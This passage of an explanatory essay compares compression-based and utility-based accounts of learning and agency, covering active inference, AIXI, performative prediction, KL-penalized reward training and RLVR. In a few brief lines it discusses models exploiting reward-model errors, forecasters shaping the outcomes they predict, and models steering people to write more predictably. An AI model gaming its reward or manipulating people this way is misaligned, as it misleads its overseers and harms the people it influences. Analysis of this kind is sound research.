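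The translation can fail if Z depends on the prediction. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 5, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a patient has a 20% chance of being ill. Predicting illness has the lower expected loss, 0.8 compared with 1.0. But with β = ln 2, Z is 1.5 if we predict illness and about 1.03 if we predict health. Predicting health then has the shorter expected code length, 1.04 bits compared with 1.39, even though it is the worse decision. Grünwald avoids this by requiring Z to be the same for every input. Wentworth's construction doesn't need this requirement because it uses one code, with one Z, for all the agent's options.

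The scale factor also matters more for a learner than for an agent. Changing a never affects an agent's choices, but MDL adds the code length of the data to that of the hypothesis, and β sets their relative weight. Suppose a hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe than its rival and makes eight fewer mistakes. If each mistake adds one bit to the code length of the data, MDL picks the rival. With β = ln 9, each mistake adds 3.17 bits, so the longer hypothesis saves 25 bits on the data and MDL picks it instead. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, study the same choice of scale for learners that combine a prior with the exponential of any loss. They cite a regression example in which no model is correct and the standard scale gives dramatically worse results than the right one.

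### What changes and what stays fixed

Both constructions minimize an average code length. Grünwald's learner does this by searching for a hypothesis, and therefore a code, that describes fixed data briefly. Wentworth's agent has a fixed code, which comes from its utility function, and changes the world until that code describes it briefly.

Bob and Alice's four-word vocabularies, used earlier to introduce cross-entropy, show how different the results can be. Encoding Alice's speech in Bob's code takes 2.25 bits per word.

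| What can change | Best result | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| Only the code | A code designed for Alice's speech | 1.75 |
| Only Alice's speech | Alice says nothing but "dog" | 1 |
| Both | Alice repeats one word, and the code gives it a probability of 1 | 0 |

A learner has to stop at the entropy of Alice's speech, but an agent with Bob's code can get down to 1 bit by persuading her to talk only about dogs. If the code and the speech can both change, any word will do, and nothing in the code length determines which. (Active inference, a theory of perception and action that includes Wentworth's expected code length as one of its terms, allows changes to both beliefs and the world.)

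The notation alone doesn't rule out any behavior. We can write a utility function for a broken thermostat as easily as for a base model by giving 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else, and Wentworth's formula turns that function into a code. The equivalence also doesn't show that a system contains a model of the world or searches for plans. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, said the ultimate goal of Wentworth's series of posts was to prove that systems which steer distant parts of the world probably do both, and he offered $5,000 for a proof.

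To predict a model's behavior under either view, we have to specify what was fixed during training and what could vary. When a base model learns from stored text, only its parameters can vary, so it can lower its loss only by predicting better. When developers then train the model on rewards, often with a penalty on its KL divergence from the base model, the reward function stays fixed and the model's outputs vary. If engineers instead compared several models by their log loss on later text that each model had helped to shape, a model could get a lower loss by predicting people's writing more accurately or by getting people to write more predictably.

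## Whether compression alone can tell a system what to do

An agent that can change both its code and its surroundings can bring its code length close to zero by staying somewhere monotonous, such as a dark, silent room. The input there never changes, so the agent can soon predict all of it. If animals wanted only predictable input, we would expect them to find such a room and never leave.

This is the *dark-room problem*, an objection to a theory of the brain called *active inference*. On that theory, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston did most to develop, perception, learning and action all serve to reduce *surprise*. Surprise here means the code length of an animal's sensory input under its own model of the world. (An animal can't calculate this exactly, so the theory has it reduce an upper limit called *free energy*.)

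### The reply from active inference

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the model as well as the input, so a creature whose model predicts food and movement will find a dark room very surprising.

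Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.80 to being fed, 0.19 to searching for food, and 0.01 to sitting hungry in the dark.

| Behaviour | What the animal observes | Entropy of the input | Average surprise under its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark room | Always dark and hungry | 0 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Look for food | Fed 70% of the time, searching 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.94 bits |

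The dark room has the lower entropy, but looking for food has the lower surprise, so this animal leaves the room.

The reply works only if the model stays fixed. An ordinary compressor would adapt to the dark, and once its model gave darkness and hunger a probability of 0.99, the surprise would be about 0.01 bits. So some expectations must stay fixed whatever the evidence. Friston attributes them to evolution, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an innate aversion to dehydration as an example. Some animals do expect darkness, such as those that live in caves. Friston admits that the argument is a tautology, and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the creatures that exist are those fit enough to exist.

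Thornton, the information theorist, objects that almost any behaviour then counts as reducing surprise. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, each with a different model, when a pink blob appears in the picture. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge, another does nothing, a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees. All four are reducing surprise. Friston answers that in any given environment one model has the lowest average surprise, and selection would favour it. Clark, the philosopher, points out that a wood supports many kinds of animal, and doubts that the theory can determine which is best.

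### Preferences written as predictions

The fixed probabilities in the table serve as a utility function. Under the conversion between utilities and code lengths, being fed is worth 6.3 bits more to this animal than sitting hungry in the dark. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point formally. Inference with an unbiased model doesn't by itself lead to adaptive behaviour, so active inference biases the model towards rewarding observations. Control as inference, a rival method, keeps the model of the world accurate and represents success with a separate variable. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) calls the preference term "utility".

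*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) shows how much an agent's behaviour depends on this term. Simulated agents had to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one. They all learned in the same way but had four different sets of preferences. When the preferences strongly favoured one square at each step of a route, all ten agents succeeded in every attempt from the eighth onwards. When the preferences covered only the final goal, agents succeeded less often but learned more about how the grid worked. Active inference agents generally can't learn their preferences, so someone has to specify them. In tasks borrowed from reinforcement learning, researchers often copy the preferences from the reward.

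Active inference still differs from ordinary reward maximization in that its formula also counts the information an action is expected to provide about the state of the world, measured in the same units as the preferences. Gaining one bit of information counts as much as doubling the preferred probability of an observation. A reward maximizer would give up reward for information only if it expected to use the information later. Active inference agents are therefore more inclined to explore, although seeking information would not by itself make an animal eat. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that these agents often do about as well as standard methods on reinforcement learning benchmarks.

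Some neuroscientists think the theory goes wrong by merging beliefs and desires. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) notes that a belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. A single prediction can't do both jobs. If it represents a person's hand around a mug, where they want it to be, it can't also represent where the hand actually is. Active inference handles this by having the brain give less weight to evidence about the hand until the movement is complete. Yet people can watch their hand as they reach and correct the movement along the way. Drug addicts can also feel a strong urge to take a drug that they expect not to enjoy.

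Defenders have two main answers. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, hold that certain "first priors" take priority over other predictions and can therefore motivate action. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. These answers may describe the brain correctly, but they don't remove the need for utility, because a prediction that persists despite contrary evidence and makes an animal act until it comes true is effectively a preference.

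### Rewarding progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber avoids the dark room without adding a preference for food. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that an agent should receive a reward whenever its compressor improves. The reward is the number of bits saved:

reward = length of the history under the old compressor − length of the same history under the new one.

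Suppose an agent can watch one of three screens, each showing 1,000 black or white dots in an hour. The first shows random noise. The second shows only black dots, and the agent already knows this. The third repeats three black dots and a white one, but so far the agent has noticed only that a quarter of the dots are white. The lengths below include the description of the pattern, and the short ones are rough.

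| Screen | Old compressor | New compressor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| Always black | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| Repeated pattern | 811 bits | 30 bits | 781 |

An agent rewarded for short codes would watch the black screen, while one rewarded for surprise would watch the noise. Schmidhuber's 1990 system had the second weakness because it rewarded prediction errors. Rewarding progress leads the agent to the third screen, but once it has worked out the pattern there, that screen gives it no more reward than the noise.

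Both compressors have to encode the same history. If the agent instead compared the code length of yesterday's data with that of today's, it could watch noise one day and the black screen the next, and collect 990 bits of reward without learning anything.

The compressor's own length matters too. If we measure code length by log loss alone, the agent's lifetime rewards add up to its prequential regret, so a network that memorized the noise would earn about 1,000 bits of reward. Counting the compressor's length prevents this, because storing the noise takes as many bits as it saves.

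Schmidhuber uses the idea to explain why people enjoy music, jokes and science. A song we have just heard ten times is too predictable, and one in a completely unfamiliar style seems arbitrary, so we prefer something in between. These explanations are plausible but informal. He also reports experiments in which a curiosity reward helped agents collect ordinary rewards faster.

Compression progress tells an agent what to do by serving as a reward, which a standard reinforcement learning method then maximizes. This reward covers only exploration. Schmidhuber keeps external rewards, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall, in a separate term and suggests adding the two. Someone then has to decide how many bits a collision is worth, which the compressor can't determine.

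### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, keeps beliefs and goals apart from the start. Its beliefs come from Solomonoff's mixture of all programs, and its goal is a reward that arrives from outside. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step k of a life of m steps it takes the action

a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

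Reading from right to left, the agent does the following:

1. It considers every program q that could be running its environment. Such a program takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The agent discards programs that disagree with what has happened so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length.
2. For each possible future, it adds up the rewards from now until the end of its life.
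3. It averages these totals over the possible observations and rewards, and takes the best action at each step. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before it chooses the next.

Suppose AIXI has two levers and only two programs remain. In both, the left lever gives 1 point. The right lever gives nothing in the shorter program, which is 3 bits long, and 4 points in the longer one, which is 5 bits long. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% of the total. The right lever therefore gives 0.8 points on average, so AIXI chooses the left lever if only one pull remains. If ten pulls remain, it tries the right lever first. If that gives nothing, AIXI can still get 9 points from the left lever, and if it gives 4 points, AIXI can get 40 in total by pulling it every time. The average is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 40 = 15.2 points, compared with 10 for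 always pulling the left lever.

Other goals lead to different behaviour from exactly the same beliefs.

| What the agent maximizes | What it does with ten pulls |
|---|---|
| Reward | Tries the right lever, then uses whichever pays more |
| Minus the reward | Tries the right lever, then uses whichever pays less |
| Predictability of the results | Pulls the left lever every time |
| Compression progress | Tries the right lever at some point (saving 0.72 bits on average), and otherwise has no preference |

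The third agent never finds out what the right lever does, so its situation resembles the dark room. The mixture supplies the probabilities in every row, but only the sum in square brackets determines which lever is better. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to other utility functions.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper limit of a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the measure, but a program called MC-AIXI-CTW approximates AIXI. It uses a method from data compression to form its beliefs and searches through possible moves to make its choices. Hutter reports that it learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

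A bad choice of universal computer, which sets the prior, is also more dangerous for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor with a bad prior makes a limited number of extra errors, because the data keep arriving and correct it. An agent's actions affect which data it receives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which makes AIXI nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will end all rewards forever. The agent may then never depart from that policy and so never discover its mistake.

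### "Reward is enough"

AIXI treats prediction and reward as separate components. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue instead in *Reward is enough* that prediction, like every other part of intelligence, can be understood as serving reward. To reduce its hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. Even a reward of one point for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help.

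Silver and colleagues claim that many simple rewards would produce the same broad abilities in a rich enough environment. This is stronger than the claim that, for any given behaviour, some reward can produce it, which they acknowledge is trivial. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded either directly.

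"Reward is Enough" (Silver et al., 2021) argues that prediction can't fully explain intelligence because it provides no principle for choosing actions, and that reducing surprise can't direct an agent towards a wide range of goals. The paper accepts that models trained to predict text have made progress on grammar, summaries and dialogue. But it argues that people also use language to influence others, as a salesperson does, and that no stored text covers every situation in which someone will need to persuade or warn.

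TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticises Silver and colleagues for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as the reward and favour a separate component for each objective. Silver and colleagues had already said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. That is true once someone has chosen the weights, but a system that keeps the objectives separate can change the weights later.

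Another difficulty is that a reward gives the learner little information. The result of a game without draws carries at most one bit, however many moves led to it, whereas a model that predicts text gets feedback on every word. Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can also learn to predict its observations and use those predictions to plan. This is reasonable, but their claim then concerns the purpose of prediction. The compression view can still explain how the agent learns to predict and why what it learns carries over to new situations.

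### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can affect events because people react to it. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes it as common whenever predictions are about people, and sometimes the effect is the purpose, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it.

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a bank will fail. Depositors react, and the true probability of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8p.

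| Announced probability | True probability | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | 0.66 bits |
| 20% | 26% | 0.84 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 96% | 87% | 0.66 bits |

*Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two goals for a forecaster in this position. A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces. Here only the forecast of 50% is stable. A model is *performatively optimal* if its loss on the data it produces is at least as low as any other model's loss on the data that the other model would produce. Forecasts of about 4% and 96% are both optimal. Neither is accurate, because an optimal forecaster gives up some accuracy to make the outcome more predictable. The two forecasts give the same code length, although one keeps most banks open and the other makes most of them fail, so only a preference about banks could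 decide between them.

Training on a fixed dataset gives a model no incentive to influence events, because the records stay the same whatever it predicts. Suppose the model forecasts that 20% of banks will fail, and the records show that 26% did. Raising the forecast by one percentage point reduces the loss on those records by about 0.005 bits, so training raises it. If we also counted the extra failures that the higher forecast would cause, which ordinary training ignores, the loss would rise by about 0.010 bits overall, and lowering the forecast would be better.

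A model can still influence events without any incentive to do so. If the forecaster retrains on each year's results, its forecast rises from 20% to 26%, then to 31%, and eventually approaches 50%. Each update only corrects an error, yet the failure rate almost doubles. Forecasts slightly above or below 50% have a lower loss, so retraining has led to a local maximum of the loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on its own data.

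Retraining doesn't always converge. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that prompts public health measures and then looks wrong because they worked. In an extreme case, if a forecast of p always made the true probability 1 − p, a forecast of 20% would lead to a rate of 80%, retraining on that would produce a forecast of 80%, the rate would fall to 20%, and so on forever. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), researchers have worked out when retraining converges to a stable model with nearly minimal loss. One condition is that the data must not be too sensitive to the forecast.

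Checking forecasts against results may not reveal that the forecasts influenced the results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape the data, yet whose predictions no efficient test from a chosen class can tell from the true outcomes. The 50% forecast in the table is a simple case, since half of the banks do fail. To detect the influence, we have to compare the results with what would have happened under a different forecast. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) makes the same distinction, judging stability in hindsight and optimality by comparison with what other forecasts would have produced.

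Developers can create an incentive to influence events if they select models by their consequences. Suppose they try bank-failure forecasts of 4%, 20% and 50% in three similar regions and keep the one with the lowest log loss. They will keep the 4% forecast, even though banks in that region fail three times as often as it predicts. Reinforcement learning would push a model in the same direction if the reward were minus the log loss on events that the model's own forecasts had affected.

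## What reward training does to a trained predictor

Developers usually turn a base model into a product by training it further on rewards. The model writes a reply, a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the reply directly, for instance by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on code.

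Before reward training, the model's probabilities approximate how people write. Reward training changes those probabilities. Some developers, but not all, limit the change with a penalty for departing from the original distribution.

### Why the top score takes everything

Let π(x) be the probability that the model writes text x, and let r(x) be the reward for x. Plain reward training maximizes the expected reward,

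J = Σ π(x) · r(x).

Suppose text B scores 1 and text C scores 1.1. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to C raises J by 0.001, no matter how rare B already is. The model that maximizes J therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie for the highest score.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*. It can happen even with a perfect reward and good exploration. For example, a model that maximized a perfect measure of poem quality would write the same poem every time. The paper cites studies that found less fluent and less varied output after reward training in summarization, story generation, dialogue and programming, among other tasks.

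Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even when a person wants only the best summary, because it shows how uncertain the model is. In translation, the single most probable output is often poor, and methods that draw on the whole distribution do better.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model π₀:

J = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

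The number β sets how much reward a given departure must earn. To find the best π, we define a target distribution

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β · [ln π\*(x) − ln π₀(x) + ln Z].

The KL divergence, in natural-logarithm units, is the average of ln π(x) − ln π₀(x) over the model's own texts. If we substitute both expressions into J, the ln π₀ terms cancel and leave

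J = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is π\*.

Suppose the base model answers a question with text A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A is wrong and scores 0, while B and C are right and score 1. In the last three rows of the table, C scores slightly higher than B.

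| Rewards for A, B, C | β | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (base model) | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 bits |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1.55 bits |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 1.55 bits |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.94 bits |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 bits |

With equal rewards, B and C keep the 3 to 2 ratio they had in the base model, even when β is so small that A has almost disappeared. If C's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, the difference has little effect at β = 1, but at β = 0.01 it gives C more than 99.99% of the probability. The penalty prevents collapse only if β is large enough relative to the differences in reward. At β = 1 the entropy rises slightly, because training takes probability away from the most common answer.

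Each point of reward shortens a text's codeword by 1.44 bits at β = 1 and by 14.4 bits at β = 0.1, compared with a text that scores 0. Wentworth's construction converts utilities to codeword lengths in the same way, but it starts from codewords of equal length instead of the base model's code. His agent preferred the best outcome for certain to a lottery that matched its target distribution. With the KL penalty, the lottery scores higher than the certain outcome because the penalty also rewards entropy.

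### Reward as evidence

The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes's rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood.

Korbak and colleagues derive this from *control as inference*, a framework that treats choosing an action as inferring what probably happened. We imagine an event called success, whose probability given text x is exp(r(x)/β), with the rewards shifted so that none is above zero. We then compute the probability that the model wrote each text, given that success occurred. In the example, the shifted rewards are −1, 0 and 0, so at β = 1 the three texts succeed with probabilities 0.37, 1 and 1. The overall probability of success is 0.68, so the probability of A given success is 0.5 × 0.37 / 0.68 = 27%, as in the table.

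The same interpretation applies to methods that involve no training. If a chatbot must never swear, we can let the base model write replies and discard any that contain swear words. The remaining replies keep their relative probabilities, which is what Bayes's rule gives when a reply that contains swear words has zero probability of success.

### The two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so a network that can't match the target exactly may have a low divergence in one direction and a high one in the other. Suppose the target assigns 49.5% probability to each of two good replies and 1% to a garbled mixture of them. A narrow model assigns 98% to one good reply and 1% to each of the other two texts. A broad model assigns equal probability to all three.

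| Divergence | Average taken over | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π\*) | The model's own texts | 0.91 bits | 1.31 bits |
| KL(π\* ‖ π) | The target's texts | 2.30 bits | 0.51 bits |

Training on stored text minimizes a divergence averaged over other people's texts. A model that assigns almost no probability to a common sentence in those texts needs many bits to encode it, so this training favours broad models. Penalized reward training instead minimizes a divergence averaged over the model's own texts. The broad model scores worse here because it writes garbled replies a third of the time, while the narrow model loses little by leaving out the second good reply.

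The penalty for diverging from the base model has the same bias. A model that never writes half of what the base model would have written, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, has a divergence of only one bit per text, however long the texts are. Reward training can therefore remove a lot of variety while incurring only a small penalty.

### Inference or reward maximization?

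Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. We can write the penalized objective as an ordinary expected reward, but the reward for a text is then

r(x) + β · [ln π₀(x) − ln π(x)],

which changes whenever the model changes. Nothing in reinforcement learning explains why anyone would choose such a reward, whereas the Bayesian derivation produces it. They also compare results. Reward training without a penalty degenerates, while a method called Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes the divergence in the other direction and doesn't amount to maximizing a reward, performs about as well as penalized reward training. They conclude that the penalized method succeeds because it matches a distribution.

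Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes an experiment that used ordinary prediction to align models with human preferences. His team scored the training text according to those preferences and trained models from the start to predict text given its score. These models behaved better than those trained with the other methods the team tried for using preferences in pretraining. Using preferences from the start also tended to work better than adding them only afterwards.

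One objection to reading reward training as Bayesian inference is that Bayes's rule doesn't determine β. Developers choose it according to how much reward they want and how much damage to the text they will accept. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises each factor exp(r(x)) to the tenth power, as if we had counted the same evidence ten times. The reward can also be wrong, because reward models have errors that a language model can learn to exploit. If a garbled reply mistakenly scores highest, a small β makes the model write it nearly always.

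Without any penalty, reward training can change even the 3 : 2 ratio between equally good answers. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable number that sets its relative weight, as in the final layer of a language model. In the three-answer example with rewards 0, 1 and 1, the standard gradient for each number is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. That gives −0.25 for A, +0.15 for B and +0.10 for C. After one step of size 1, the ratio of B to C rises from 3 : 2 to about 3.15 : 2, although both answers have the same reward, because the more common answer gets more reinforcement.

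Many developers of reasoning models leave out the KL penalty, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as optional in RLVR. Korbak and colleagues' argument implies that training without it is plain reward maximization. A model trained this way may still stay close to its starting point, because it learns only from texts that it already tends to write. According to the forum summary *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, *RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning damages performance on other tasks less than supervised training on the same task does, and attributed this to a smaller KL divergence from the original model.

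Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account gives little help in choosing training settings and doesn't yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π\* does give this pattern close to the base model. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 1, lowering β from 10 to 5 doubles the gain in expected reward, from 0.025 to 0.050, and quadruples the divergence. But this explains the experiments only if training passes through the optimum for successive values of β, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

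The Bayesian reading is more specific when β is large enough to matter, because it predicts how often the model will give each of several equally good answers. As β approaches zero, the rewards determine nearly everything, and the base model affects only the choice among equally good answers.

### How much variety models lose

Recent experiments on mathematics confirm that reward training usually reduces variety, but they also show that it doesn't have to. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tracked the entropy of its next-token probabilities. In ordinary RLVR, entropy quickly fell to a low level, and models with lower entropy gave less varied replies. Entropy also fell on unrelated prompts, though less than on mathematics. The model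 also became overconfident.

The team then added an entropy bonus that applied whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, recovered, and then stayed near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and ended higher than in ordinary training, where it had levelled off early. The model therefore didn't have to lose variety in its outputs to improve.

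Small technical choices had a large effect on the collapse. By default, the training algorithm stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% in one round of updates, so a token at 1% gets little further than 1.2%, while a token at 80% can reach 96%. Raising this limit to 28% helped rare tokens in successful replies and was enough to prevent the collapse. The collapse was worse with less varied training problems or more updates on each batch of replies. Jin and colleagues traced most of the collapse to tokens in replies that had scored better than average, which is consistent with common successes getting the most reinforcement.

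Loss of variety does the most harm when a user can try many times. In the same experiments, entropy had almost no correlation with a model's average score on three of the mathematics tests (between −0.15 and 0.09), but it did correlate with the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts (between 0.46 and 0.59). On a programming test, however, models with lower entropy had much better average scores.

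*Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar problem outside language. A program that generates chess positions tended to collapse during reward training. Specifying which move had to be the solution reduced the collapse, because different required moves forced the program to produce different positions. With that change, reward training even made the positions slightly more novel.

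### Selecting abilities or teaching them

If reward training multiplies the base model's probability for each text by some factor, it should mostly make existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The following invented example shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Chance per attempt, problem 1 | Chance per attempt, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
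|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In tests of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images, the reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. The base models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the reasoning that the reward-trained models produced.

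Yue and colleagues argue that 128 to 1,024 attempts are feasible in practice, in reply to the objection that even random typing would eventually solve a problem. To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, they also read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 and the trained model for 23. Training a model on the output of a stronger one (*distillation*) did extend what it could solve, so the limit comes from the training method, not the size of the network.

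The training algorithm can reward only replies that the model actually produces. The target formula alone doesn't impose this limit, because a language model gives every text some probability and a large enough reward can raise any of them. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. The model would then produce the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, so training would almost never have a chance to reward it. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the chance of a full solution rises to about 35%, and training can reward it directly.

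Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Sun, Cao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new, but only with suitable training. *Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL Interplay* summarizes a controlled study from Carnegie Mellon University in which pass@128 itself improved, provided pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

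Like a yes-or-no label, a yes-or-no reward carries very little information when one result is almost certain. This helps explain why a model learns little from problems it nearly always fails or nearly always solves, and why the problems have to be at the edge of its ability.

Chess is a useful test because most language models have learned much less about it than about mathematics. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained models with rewards on Lichess chess puzzles and found only limited strategic reasoning. The base models often did not understand basic rules, and the researchers suspect that pretraining included too little chess. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) instead supplies the missing knowledge through training examples that combine a chess program's expertise with a language model's explanations.

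What a model learns before reward training also affects how it reasons afterwards. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, one model first learned to name the best chess move directly. After reward training it played best, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Another model, which first learned from sequences of several moves, played about equally well, and its reasoning matched its moves. Reward training clearly improved move quality in this study, so chess doesn't rule out large gains when earlier training has prepared the model.

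Under the compression view, measuring how much information the extra training must supply helps show whether it selects an existing ability or teaches a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from training all of them. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, far too few to contain the ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* recovered much of the reasoning performance of a model with 32 billion parameters using 29 worked solutions from a stronger model. The same solutions barely helped the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters or made them worse, presumably because the smaller models had less latent ability.

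*Bits That Count* uses excess description length to compare bringing out an existing ability with teaching a new one, and finds that the former takes orders of magnitude less information. Donoway and colleagues also taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before training it on a task that used the skill. With the ability already in place, the model needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task. These measurements come from supervised training, and Donoway and colleagues note that reinforcement learning will need further theory. In reinforcement learning, the training signal is a score for replies that the model wrote itself, so a sender has no fixed list of labels to encode.

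## Differing predictions about calibration, guessing and common answers

Suppose a model's training data suggests a 60% chance that a minor painter was born in Leeds, 30% for York and 10% for Hull. The model's best response depends on the scoring rule. The table compares three policies by log loss on the true answer and by average points under three grading schemes, each of which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know".

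| Policy | Log loss | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer Leeds, York or Hull 60%, 30% and 10% of the time | 1.30 bits | 0.46 | −0.08 | −1.16 |
| Always answer Leeds | infinite | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Always say "I don't know" | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal its beliefs. Raising Leeds to 98% and splitting the rest equally would increase the loss to 2.68 bits, because York and Hull would then take many bits to encode. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading favors always answering Leeds. If an error loses 3 points, that answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should not answer. In general, if an error loses L points, answering is better than not answering only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% when L is 3.

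The compression view therefore predicts that a base model will be *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives answers a probability of 60%, about 60% of them are right. The utility view's prediction depends on how answers are scored. If they are graded right or wrong, it predicts a model that nearly always gives its top answer and so looks far too certain. If the score is log loss, it also predicts calibration.

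### Confidence in a meaning

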